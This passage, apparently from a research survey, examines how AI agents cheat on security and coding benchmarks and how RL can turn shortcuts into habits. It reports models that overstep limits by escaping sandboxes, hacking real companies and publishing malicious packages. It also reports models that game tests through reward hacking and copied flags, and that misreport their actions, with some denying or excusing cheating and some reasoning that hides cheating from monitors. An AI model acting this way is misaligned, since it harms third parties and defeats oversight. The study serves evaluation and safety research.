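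Web search made little difference in the original Cybench experiments of 2024. With three attempts per task, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15%. Each change amounts to one of the 40 tasks. Many of the challenges were only a few months old, and models then may also have been worse at using search results. Outside security, Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

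### Tracing a flag to its source

CAISI searched mainly for known kinds of cheating. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, Milner, Shao and colleagues instead checked whether the transcript of each successful run showed the agent earning the flag. They applied their method, CTF-Abacus, to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attempts covered 240 challenges from four collections, two of which were InterCode-CTF and Cybench.

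CTF-Abacus first splits a run into steps, each consisting of an action and its output. It then searches the text for the first appearance of the flag, which may be in output from the challenge, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Finally, an AI judge looks for the first step in which the agent actually exploited the target. This requires judgement, so Milner and colleagues ran the whole analysis with two AI judges from different companies.

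CTF-Abacus counts a run as a demonstrated exploit if the flag came from the challenge after such a step, and treats the flag as exposed if it came from the challenge without one. Human reviewers judged the origin of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. They concluded that the models had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from training. One had leaked from the context of the run, one was a lucky guess, and the origin of one remained unclear.

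The order of the steps was essential. Milner and colleagues also tried a simple detector based on the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28% of the properly supported flags as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was nearly useless for distinguishing them. A command that lists the readable text in a program, for example, may be a sensible part of the analysis or may just print a flag that somebody left exposed.

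Agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them after a demonstrated exploit. They worked out another 10.9% in their reasoning, and the remaining 16.2% had neither a demonstrated exploit nor supporting reasoning. The share with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four collections.

Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed in the challenge, and only 17 came from recall or an outside source. The exposed flags are harder to interpret.

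To check the judgements, security researchers reviewed a 10% sample (92 runs) without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "demonstrated exploit" verdicts and 86.7% of the "exposed flag" verdicts. A tenth of the 151 "exposed flag" verdicts is about 15, so the second figure probably reflects two disagreements in 15 cases. A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 62% to 96%.

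A solution may be intended even when there is no evidence of an exploit. CTF-Abacus doesn't use the challenge authors' reference solutions, so it can't compare an agent's route with the intended one. In a beginner's forensics challenge, finding readable text in a file may be the intended solution. A cryptography challenge may require only a calculation, which a strong model can do in its reasoning without running code. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even human reviewers can't always tell the difference.

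An agent can also demonstrate an exploit by attacking a flaw the author never noticed, which makes its solution unintended. The 72.9% therefore probably includes some unintended solutions, just as the 16.2% includes some intended ones.

Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31%. All six models recovered the flag for Robust CBC, a cryptography challenge, without carrying out the intended attack, because the challenge exposed the flag. In the original competition, the first team took 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve it, longer than for any other Cybench task. Human teams would likely have solved it much sooner if the flag had been exposed to them too, so the fault probably arose when someone rebuilt the challenge or set it up for the agents.

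Robust CBC was one of only five challenges that exposed the flag to every model. Agents recovered at least one flag in 196 of the 240 challenges. In a third of those, some of the recovered flags had support and others did not, even when reasoning counts as support. The same challenge can therefore measure skill in one run but not in another.

In two runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, the agent took a shortcut after the intended route had failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the server for a Cybench web challenge. It found the organisers' public repository, read the write-up and submitted the flag given there.

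In the notation of the first section, the intended route in both runs was in *I* but not in *P*. A player in a competition would probably have complained to the organisers, but the benchmark recorded both runs as successes, with no indication that the challenges were broken.

### Agents that exploit a different flaw

Some newer benchmarks use real software with known flaws and check whether an agent exploited the right one. Each of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and asks the agent to turn the flaw into a working attack. Retrieving a protected flag proves that the attack gave the agent the intended access. AI judges then read the transcript and decide whether the agent used the specified flaw.

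| Model | Flags captured | With the specified flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All seven | 575 | 369 | 206 |

In all, 36% of the captured flags came through a flaw other than the specified one. Most often, the agent came across a more useful flaw near the specified one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the specified flaw was unusable and searched the rest of the software for another. The benchmark treats both as failures, although Wang and colleagues regard them as important evidence of capability. If the benchmark had counted every captured flag, GPT-5.5 would have had 210 successes instead of 120.

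The judges seem reliable. People independently labelled 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge counted an exploit of an unrelated flaw as the intended solution. The Claude judge was the only one used for the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so the numbers in the last column may be slightly too low for those two models.

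*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce a known flaw. A solution must crash the unrepaired version of the software but not the repaired one. Cromulence used a similar comparison in CHESS. In the experiments, across 60 projects, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired version. Most of these inputs apparently triggered a different flaw, though a few showed that the repair was incomplete. Nine of the flaws were previously unknown and still present in the latest versions.

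The check rejected these 759 inputs, so they didn't count as successes. A check that tested only for a crash in the old version would have accepted any of them that also crashed that version.

### Why the rates differ

| Review | What it counted | Count or rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Successes through online answers | 0.3% | All logs |
| Later audit, Cybench | Successes that relied on public write-ups | 3.4% | 464 successful runs |
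| Milner and colleagues, Cybench | Flags without a demonstrated exploit or derivation | 31% | Recovered flags |
| Milner and colleagues, four collections | The same | 16.2% | 1,056 recovered flags |
| Lee and colleagues, NYU CTF Bench with web search | Copied flags and use of write-ups | 71 cases | Unstated number of attempts |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | Required effect without the specified flaw | 4.8% | All logs |
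| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Flags captured by another route | 36% | 575 captured flags |

The three Cybench rates differ by a factor of about 100, in large part because they measure different things. CAISI's 0.3% might be around 1% as a share of successful runs. Milner and colleagues traced 17 of the 1,056 flags across their four collections, or 1.6%, to recall or an outside source. These figures are in the same range as the later audit's 3.4%. The much higher 31% for Cybench is the share of flags that lacked support, and most such flags across the four collections were exposed in the challenge.

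The remaining differences may have several causes. CAISI and Lee and colleagues both gave agents internet access, but only Lee and colleagues required them to search at the start. The models span about two years of development. CAISI's reviewers knew the intended solutions, while Milner and colleagues' reviewers did not. CAISI also looked mainly for kinds of cheating it had already identified, and it calls its rates lower bounds. AISI uses another definition, which also counts failed attempts.

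The task matters more than the model, at least in the runs that Milner and colleagues studied. Requiring a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by between 17% and 23%. The average reduction varied more between task collections, from 11% for CTFTiny to 30% for InterCode-CTF. CAISI's finding that several models bypassed the specified flaw on the same CVE-Bench tasks also suggests that the task matters more.

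Few of these figures can be compared with the record from human competitions. Looking up a published solution has no real equivalent in a live event, where the closest thing is getting the flag from another team. CryptoHack's figure of two in 17 is a share of challenges, while most of the rates here are shares of runs or flags. Milner and colleagues also give results per challenge, but finding a flag they class as exposed may be the intended solution, and CryptoHack counted only unintended solutions.

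ExploitGym and CHESS are a closer match because both have figures for successful attacks that did not use the designated flaw. In CHESS, 11 of 26 accepted attacks (42%) still worked after the planted flaw had been patched. The corresponding figure for ExploitGym was 36% of captured flags. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks were quite different. Cromulence wrote small programs for CHESS and did not tell the teams where the flaws were. ExploitGym uses old versions of real software, which may contain many flaws that a model already knows about, but the agent is told which one to use. In both cases, a count of successful attacks would have greatly overstated how often the solver exploited the designated flaw.

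## Whether more capable agents find more unintended solutions

The claim that more capable agents will find more unintended solutions combines four quantities that don't have to increase together. It seems obvious because finding an unintended solution takes skill.

### Four quantities in one claim

Ability is the chance that an agent finds an unintended route, and inclination is the chance that it takes a route it has found. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent passes the check by an unintended route. Reach is how far the attempt extends, from editing a file in the agent's own workspace to attacking a computer unrelated to the task.

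Suppose an agent tries the intended route first and succeeds with probability *h*. If it fails, it finds an unintended route with probability *f*, takes it with probability *t*, and passes with probability *s*. Its rate of unintended successes is then:

(1 − *h*) × *f* × *t* × *s*

The table compares three hypothetical agents that differ only in skill. Each tries half of the unintended routes it finds, and half of those attempts pass.

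| Agent | Solves the task as intended | Finds an unintended route | Unintended successes | Unintended successes if the intended route is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Middling | 50% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 1% | 20% |

The strong agent finds unintended solutions most easily, but it seldom needs them because its skill makes the intended solution easy. For example, an agent that can fix a bug in two minutes gains little by looking for a way around the tests. The strong agent therefore uses unintended solutions at about the same rate as the weak agent.

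If something blocks the intended route, more skilled agents find unintended solutions more often. The last column also applies to an agent that looks for a shortcut before trying the task properly. Studies of solvable and impossible tasks can therefore show opposite trends in the same agents.

### Flawed rewards in simple simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the claim on small, single-purpose programs that they trained with RL. They used four simulations, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they defined a true reward, which measured what a designer would really want, and they wrote nine flawed versions in total across the four. They trained the agents on a flawed reward and tracked both the flawed and the true reward.

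Some flawed rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others used a poor measure of the right goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured only part of the road network.

The researchers varied capability mainly through model size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller models let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it before it could join. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the one waiting, but it also raised the average commute time, because the waiting car's passengers were stuck.

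Larger models got worse true results under five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, so a designer who had watched only smaller models would have had little warning. The exception was insulin treatment, where larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more.

The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm as models grew. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned its reward by surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew better and also scored more game points, the true reward. Some agents still exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

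Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information, each in one simulation. Increasing each one eventually lowered the true reward, though better information lowered it only slightly. A flawed reward could cause problems even if it usually rose and fell with the true reward, as it did in three of the four cases where the researchers measured the correlation.

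These agents did not know what the designer wanted and could pursue only the reward, so they could not differ in how inclined they were to exploit a flaw. The experiment links capability to finding and exploiting a flaw, but it can't show whether an agent that understands the designer's intention will ignore that intention.

### What stronger models can find

Language models also differ greatly in ability. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests nine of them on hard security tasks and records how far each gets, from triggering a bug to completing an attack. Four models rarely got beyond triggering the bug, and four more stalled a stage later. Claude Mythos Preview reached the second-to-last stage in 21 cases and went on to the final stage in 18 of them. The other models stopped with widely varying amounts of their budget left, so a lack of time doesn't seem to explain the difference.

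Completing these attacks is the intended solution, but the same skill would help an agent attack the grader or the machine that hosts a task. Teams at the AI Cyber Challenge found more unplanted vulnerabilities in the second round than in the first, which also suggests that more capable agents find more unintended solutions, although much else changed between the rounds.

In ExploitGym, the two strongest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, captured the most flags both through the specified flaw and by other routes. The other routes accounted for 31% and 43% of their flags, respectively, well within the range of 17% to 64% for the remaining models.

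An agent may rarely take shortcuts because it doesn't find them. In one experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a machine that held a file with the answer. The experiment had six levels of difficulty for finding the file, which was easy to reach at the lowest level and encrypted in a dense tree of folders at the highest. The models used the file less often when it was harder to find.

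Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 used the file in every run at the lowest level and in none at any other. Not using it at the harder levels is little evidence of restraint, though they may have decided that playing the game was less trouble than searching. Greater skill makes the most difference with well-hidden routes like those at the harder levels, as in the earlier calculation with three testers and 500 teams.

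### When agents can see the check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied much of the early evidence that language models knowingly use unintended solutions. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

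Capability can't explain that gap, because both figures come from the same model. METR suggests that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get around and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the agent on them.

METR had the impression that o3 found unintended solutions substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured rates across models. CAISI's review slightly supports this impression, since all four Cybench successes that relied on answers found online came from o3 and GPT-5.

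The report's evidence on inclination is stronger. METR ran one task 20 times with each of four additional instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as research with real-world consequences, o3 reward hacked in 14 of the 20 runs. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

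Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, which METR discovered only by reading every run on the affected tasks, including those with unremarkable scores. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. A few used simpler methods available to them, such as starting the clock late.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the intended way to pass by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test might accept only 5. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test, so an agent that obeys will fail the altered tests. Any pass is therefore an unintended solution, and researchers can identify it without interpreting a transcript.

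ImpossibleBench tested eight models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers had changed one expected value in the tests and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, it passed only 2.9% when one value had been changed. Models that did better on the original tasks generally also passed more of the impossible ones, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

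The last column of the imaginary agents' table predicts this general trend even if all the models are equally inclined to cheat. A model that tries to cheat but can't make the shortcut work gets a perfect score for honesty. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, and they suggest that an agent has to understand the code before it can cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models trained to solve programming problems reward hacked less on a harder set of problems, where hacking was probably more difficult.

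The same model's inclination also changed sharply with its instructions and options. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under instructions to stop and report faulty tests. o3's rate was still 33% under the strict instructions. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting agents abandon a faulty task and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

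### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies have conflicting results on whether more capable agents find more or fewer unintended solutions. The clearest evidence that they find more comes from *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), in which 13 coding agents worked through repeated rounds with a public score they could see and a private one that measured real performance. Twelve exploited the evaluation at least once. After five rounds, the rank correlation between capability and exploitation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

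The correlation was weaker by the final round, partly because the researchers ranked agents' capability by their private scores. Many runs by GPT models exploited the public score early, reached a perfect result and soon stopped, which left little opportunity to improve the private score. Exploiting the public score could therefore lower an agent's capability ranking.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It compares coding agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, apparently because they built what the specification required, but it never disappeared. The gap also partly measures skill, because a badly designed program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones even if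 the agent wasn't trying to exploit the tests.

The results of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also fit the idea that skill makes shortcuts unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.5% and 86.2% of its tasks and never used an exploit. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same RL training, had a rate of 0.6%.

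That comparison comes from *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because the models also differ in training, instructions and the mix of tasks.

A model can look restrained because it does little work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took them in 76.1% of judged runs and Kimi K2.5 in 20.8%, the highest and lowest rates among seven agents. But 99 of Kimi's 178 judged runs produced no experiments at all. Its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%, so more than half of its apparently honest runs may only reflect how little it did.

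The ranking of models can even reverse between two sets of similar tasks. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), agents repaired software in environments that contained information revealing the solution. DS-V4-Flash-0731 had the lowest rate of attempted exploitation on SWE-bench Multilingual (58.7%) and the highest on DeepSWE (89.1%), although its capability was the same on both benchmarks.

A single instruction to solve the tasks independently reduced every model's rate to between 9.4% and 14.2% on the first benchmark and between 0.9% and 10.3% on the second. In *BAITBENCH*, however, a prompt about the validity of results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points, and METR's instructions hardly affected o3.

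### AISI's study of attempted cheating

AISI's July 2026 study measured how often models tried to cheat while looking for a flag in its security evaluations. Every model tried in some runs, although AISI had not prompted any to cheat. The rates in the table come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
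|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI saw no clear trend between models' capability and how often they attempted to cheat. Mythos Preview captured about 25 times as many flags as Opus 4.7 in ExploitGym, yet it attempted to cheat slightly less often in AISI's tests. GPT-5.5 captured about three times as many flags as GPT-5.4 and also attempted to cheat less often.

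The Decoder gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI thinks the details of each model's training, including its alignment training, substantially shape its behaviour. This is plausible, although the study did not vary training. The study also covered only five recent frontier models, so it could have missed a trend across weaker ones.

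In these attempts, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software in case it revealed the answer. Some tried more than one method in a single run.

AISI found these attempts by having another AI model read the whole record of each run and label both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some attempts, AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if false alarms are rare.

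If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to recognise, the measured rate of cheating could also stay level while the true rate rises. Zhong and colleagues gave models impossible tasks, so every pass was a cheat. Their AI monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cases on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on the shorter problems. The monitors sometimes accepted a model's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older software.

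AISI also tested whether models would report their own cheating. When it asked them about prohibited or suspicious actions, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Models often admitted an action but said it was permitted, which may sometimes have been a misunderstanding.

The models' visible reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI could not include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

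These rates count attempts, so they depend on both an agent's ability to think of an unintended solution and its inclination to try it. They give little information about how often attempts succeed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no case where successful cheating inflated them.

### How far an attempt reaches

An unintended solution on a sealed machine only spoils a score, but if the machine is connected to the internet, the search for one can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Several developers and evaluators disclosed such cases in 2026. In most, the designers had made a mistake, but that mistake doesn't fully explain what the models did next.

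In its July study, AISI accidentally misconfigured one task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while looking for a flag. The instructions set no limits on where to look and said that the models had no internet access, but the machines had been left connected. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude could not easily reach the simulated target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the three incidents known at the time, the models used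 only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The same outside firm, Irregular, built all four tests. It was also testing Google's Gemini models in May 2026 when they got into three companies' systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the models reportedly retrieved no information. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes the case to the testing partner's misconfiguration. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet in Irregular's tests, and that one of those tests also had a fictional target named like a real domain.

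Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this incident to a configuration error as well. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like the models in the earlier cases, and promised a full account.

Irregular was involved in the Anthropic and Google cases and some of OpenAI's, so the cases are not independent measurements of how often agents attack real systems. They do show that models from three developers would do so in similar circumstances.

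Skill mattered more in a July case involving OpenAI's models. Reuters reports that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet from an isolated environment. According to Fortune, they then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. A model that could not find such a vulnerability would have stayed inside the environment even if it had tried to get out.

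In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It pointed out that only the newest of the three models involved had stopped after realising that its target was real. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment to say that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was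 unambiguous.

The newest model may have stopped its attack by chance. When Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it usually continued. It was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but it had tried harder to find out whether its environment was real, and it later described its reasoning as biased. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain how the two models behaved.

Anthropic also built a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. If those rates carry over to real systems, newer models are less inclined to take such actions. Anthropic is cautious about that conclusion because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

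AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident, discovered on 28 July, in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

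In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's designers contributed to this incident too. They had not told the agents to avoid such actions, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

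### Which quantities rise with capability

The evidence clearly links only one of the four quantities, ability, to capability. Stronger agents find more routes of every kind, and the strongest can complete attacks that others barely begin.

How often agents succeed through unintended solutions depends on the task. The rate tends to rise with capability when the intended route is blocked, as in *ImpossibleBench*, though some Claude models are exceptions. But it can fall when the task is solvable, because strong agents often don't need a shortcut.

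More capable models are not consistently more or less inclined to try unintended solutions. Newer Claude models were less inclined to do so than some older ones in two comparisons, and AISI found no clear pattern in models' attempts. Instructions changed how often some models tried unintended solutions by far more than models usually differ from one another.

A model's capability limits how far it can get, as the OpenAI case shows, but most of the models that reached real systems did so through connections that people had left open. The incidents are too few and their circumstances too different to estimate a trend. Still, even if the rate of attempts stayed constant, the risk would rise if each attempt could go further. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more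 capable.

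## What changes when the solver is being trained

A player who finds a flag in a forgotten settings file earns points, and the effect ends with the competition unless somebody publishes the route in a write-up. An agent that finds the same flag in an evaluation makes the score unreliable, but the model stays the same. If the agent finds it during RL, the reward changes the model so that it takes the same kind of route more often.

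### From one attempt to a habit

During RL, a model usually attempts each task several times. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. In one of 16 attempts, the model searches the repository's history, finds the official fix and copies it. The tests pass, so that attempt earns the full reward. The other 15 attempts fail and earn nothing.

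The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the successful one more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution. The model now searches the history slightly more often, so it earns the reward more often, and each reward strengthens the habit.

A habit learned on one task can spread to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Developers also tend to build coding tasks in bulk. They take old bugs from public repositories, restore the code to its state before the fix, and use tests that the real fix passed. If their software leaves the later history in one repository, it has probably done so in others, and the same search for the fix will work there.

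How readily models generalize reward hacking from one problem to another seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with RL and suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize it across problems. When they trained models directly on examples of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

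Rewarding a model on one set of tasks can also change its behaviour on another in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. They then used RL to reward only correct answers to A questions. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that RL can select a whole pattern of behaviour because one part earns reward.

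### An illustration with two approaches

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes. In the other 99%, it tries the intended approach, which passes 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 1% + 9.9% = 10.9%.

The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of competing strategies change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that it is also what some standard learning rules approach as their steps become very small. If *x* is the share of attempts that use a strategy, *r* is that strategy's average reward and *R* is the average over all attempts, then:

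d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*r* − *R*)

A strategy's share grows if its reward is above the average, *R*. *R* cancels out when we compare the growth rates of two strategies, so the odds of the shortcut (its share divided by the share of the intended approach) grow at a rate equal to the difference in reward, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The odds start at 1/99, so after time *t* they are (1/99) × e<sup>0.9*t*</sup>. The unit of time depends on the size of the training steps.

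| Time | Attempts using the shortcut | Overall pass rate | Passes by the intended approach, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.9% | 9.9 |
| 2.5 | 9% | 18% | 9.1 |
| 5.1 | 50% | 55% | 5.0 |
| 7.5 | 90% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 10.2 | 99% | 99.1% | 0.1 |

The intended approach still succeeds only 10% of the time, and the agent hardly ever tries it. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think training was going very well.

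One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed about building RL environments said that developers might discard a task once its pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones, which would make this problem worse. In the example, the pass rate reaches that level when the agent uses the shortcut in two thirds of its attempts. The developer would then retire the task as learned, and the agent would still tend to use shortcuts on the next one.

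The shortcut's advantage is smaller on tasks that the agent can already do. If the intended approach succeeded 95% of the time, the difference in reward would be 0.05, and the shortcut would take 18 times as long to reach half of all attempts. Developers mostly train on tasks that a model often fails, where a dependable shortcut has a large advantage.

The replicator equation simplifies real training. Barzdukas and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, it holds exactly for a method called natural gradient ascent. With ordinary gradient ascent on the same model, rare strategies spread more slowly at first. In the example, the shortcut would take about 12 times as long to reach half of all attempts, though it would still dominate eventually.

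The equation also treats the agent's skill at each approach as fixed. In practice, the agent earns reward when the intended approach works, so it may get better at that approach. That improvement has to come early, because the useful examples disappear quickly, as the table's last column shows.

An agent may also lose approaches that it no longer uses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, common RL methods concentrate nearly all of a model's attempts at a problem on one strategy. In the paper's experiments, mainly on mathematics, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and the models became less able to use other strategies even when prompted. The experiments did not involve loopholes, but they suggest that closing a loophole late in training might leave an agent worse at the intended approach than it was when training began.

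### Routes that the model never tries

If *x* is zero, the replicator equation gives zero growth, however large the reward. The training software can reinforce only what the model does, so a loophole that never appears in an attempt has no effect on the model.

A large training run makes rare routes much more likely to appear. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training steps that each used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts. If a route works on every task and the model tries it once in 100,000 attempts, it has a 22% chance of appearing in any one step and a 99% chance of appearing within 20 steps. If the route works on only one task, the chance is 0.016% each time that task comes up. A model can therefore learn a general trick much more easily than one that relies on an oddity of a single environment.

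Experiments by AISI fit this account. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. The researchers then replaced these descriptions with prior training on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes. Two Olmo models still learned to use them, but two GPT-OSS models did not. The GPT-OSS models may never have tried the loopholes without the reminder in the prompt, even though the documents had taught them that the loopholes existed.

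Developers' quality checks can let shortcuts in. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails, and such a task may be impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before using a task. But if a task is impossible except through a shortcut that the model takes 1% of the time, the task has a 47% chance of passing this check with 64 attempts and a 72% chance with 128. If it passes, the model can learn only the shortcut from it.

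### Training on flags

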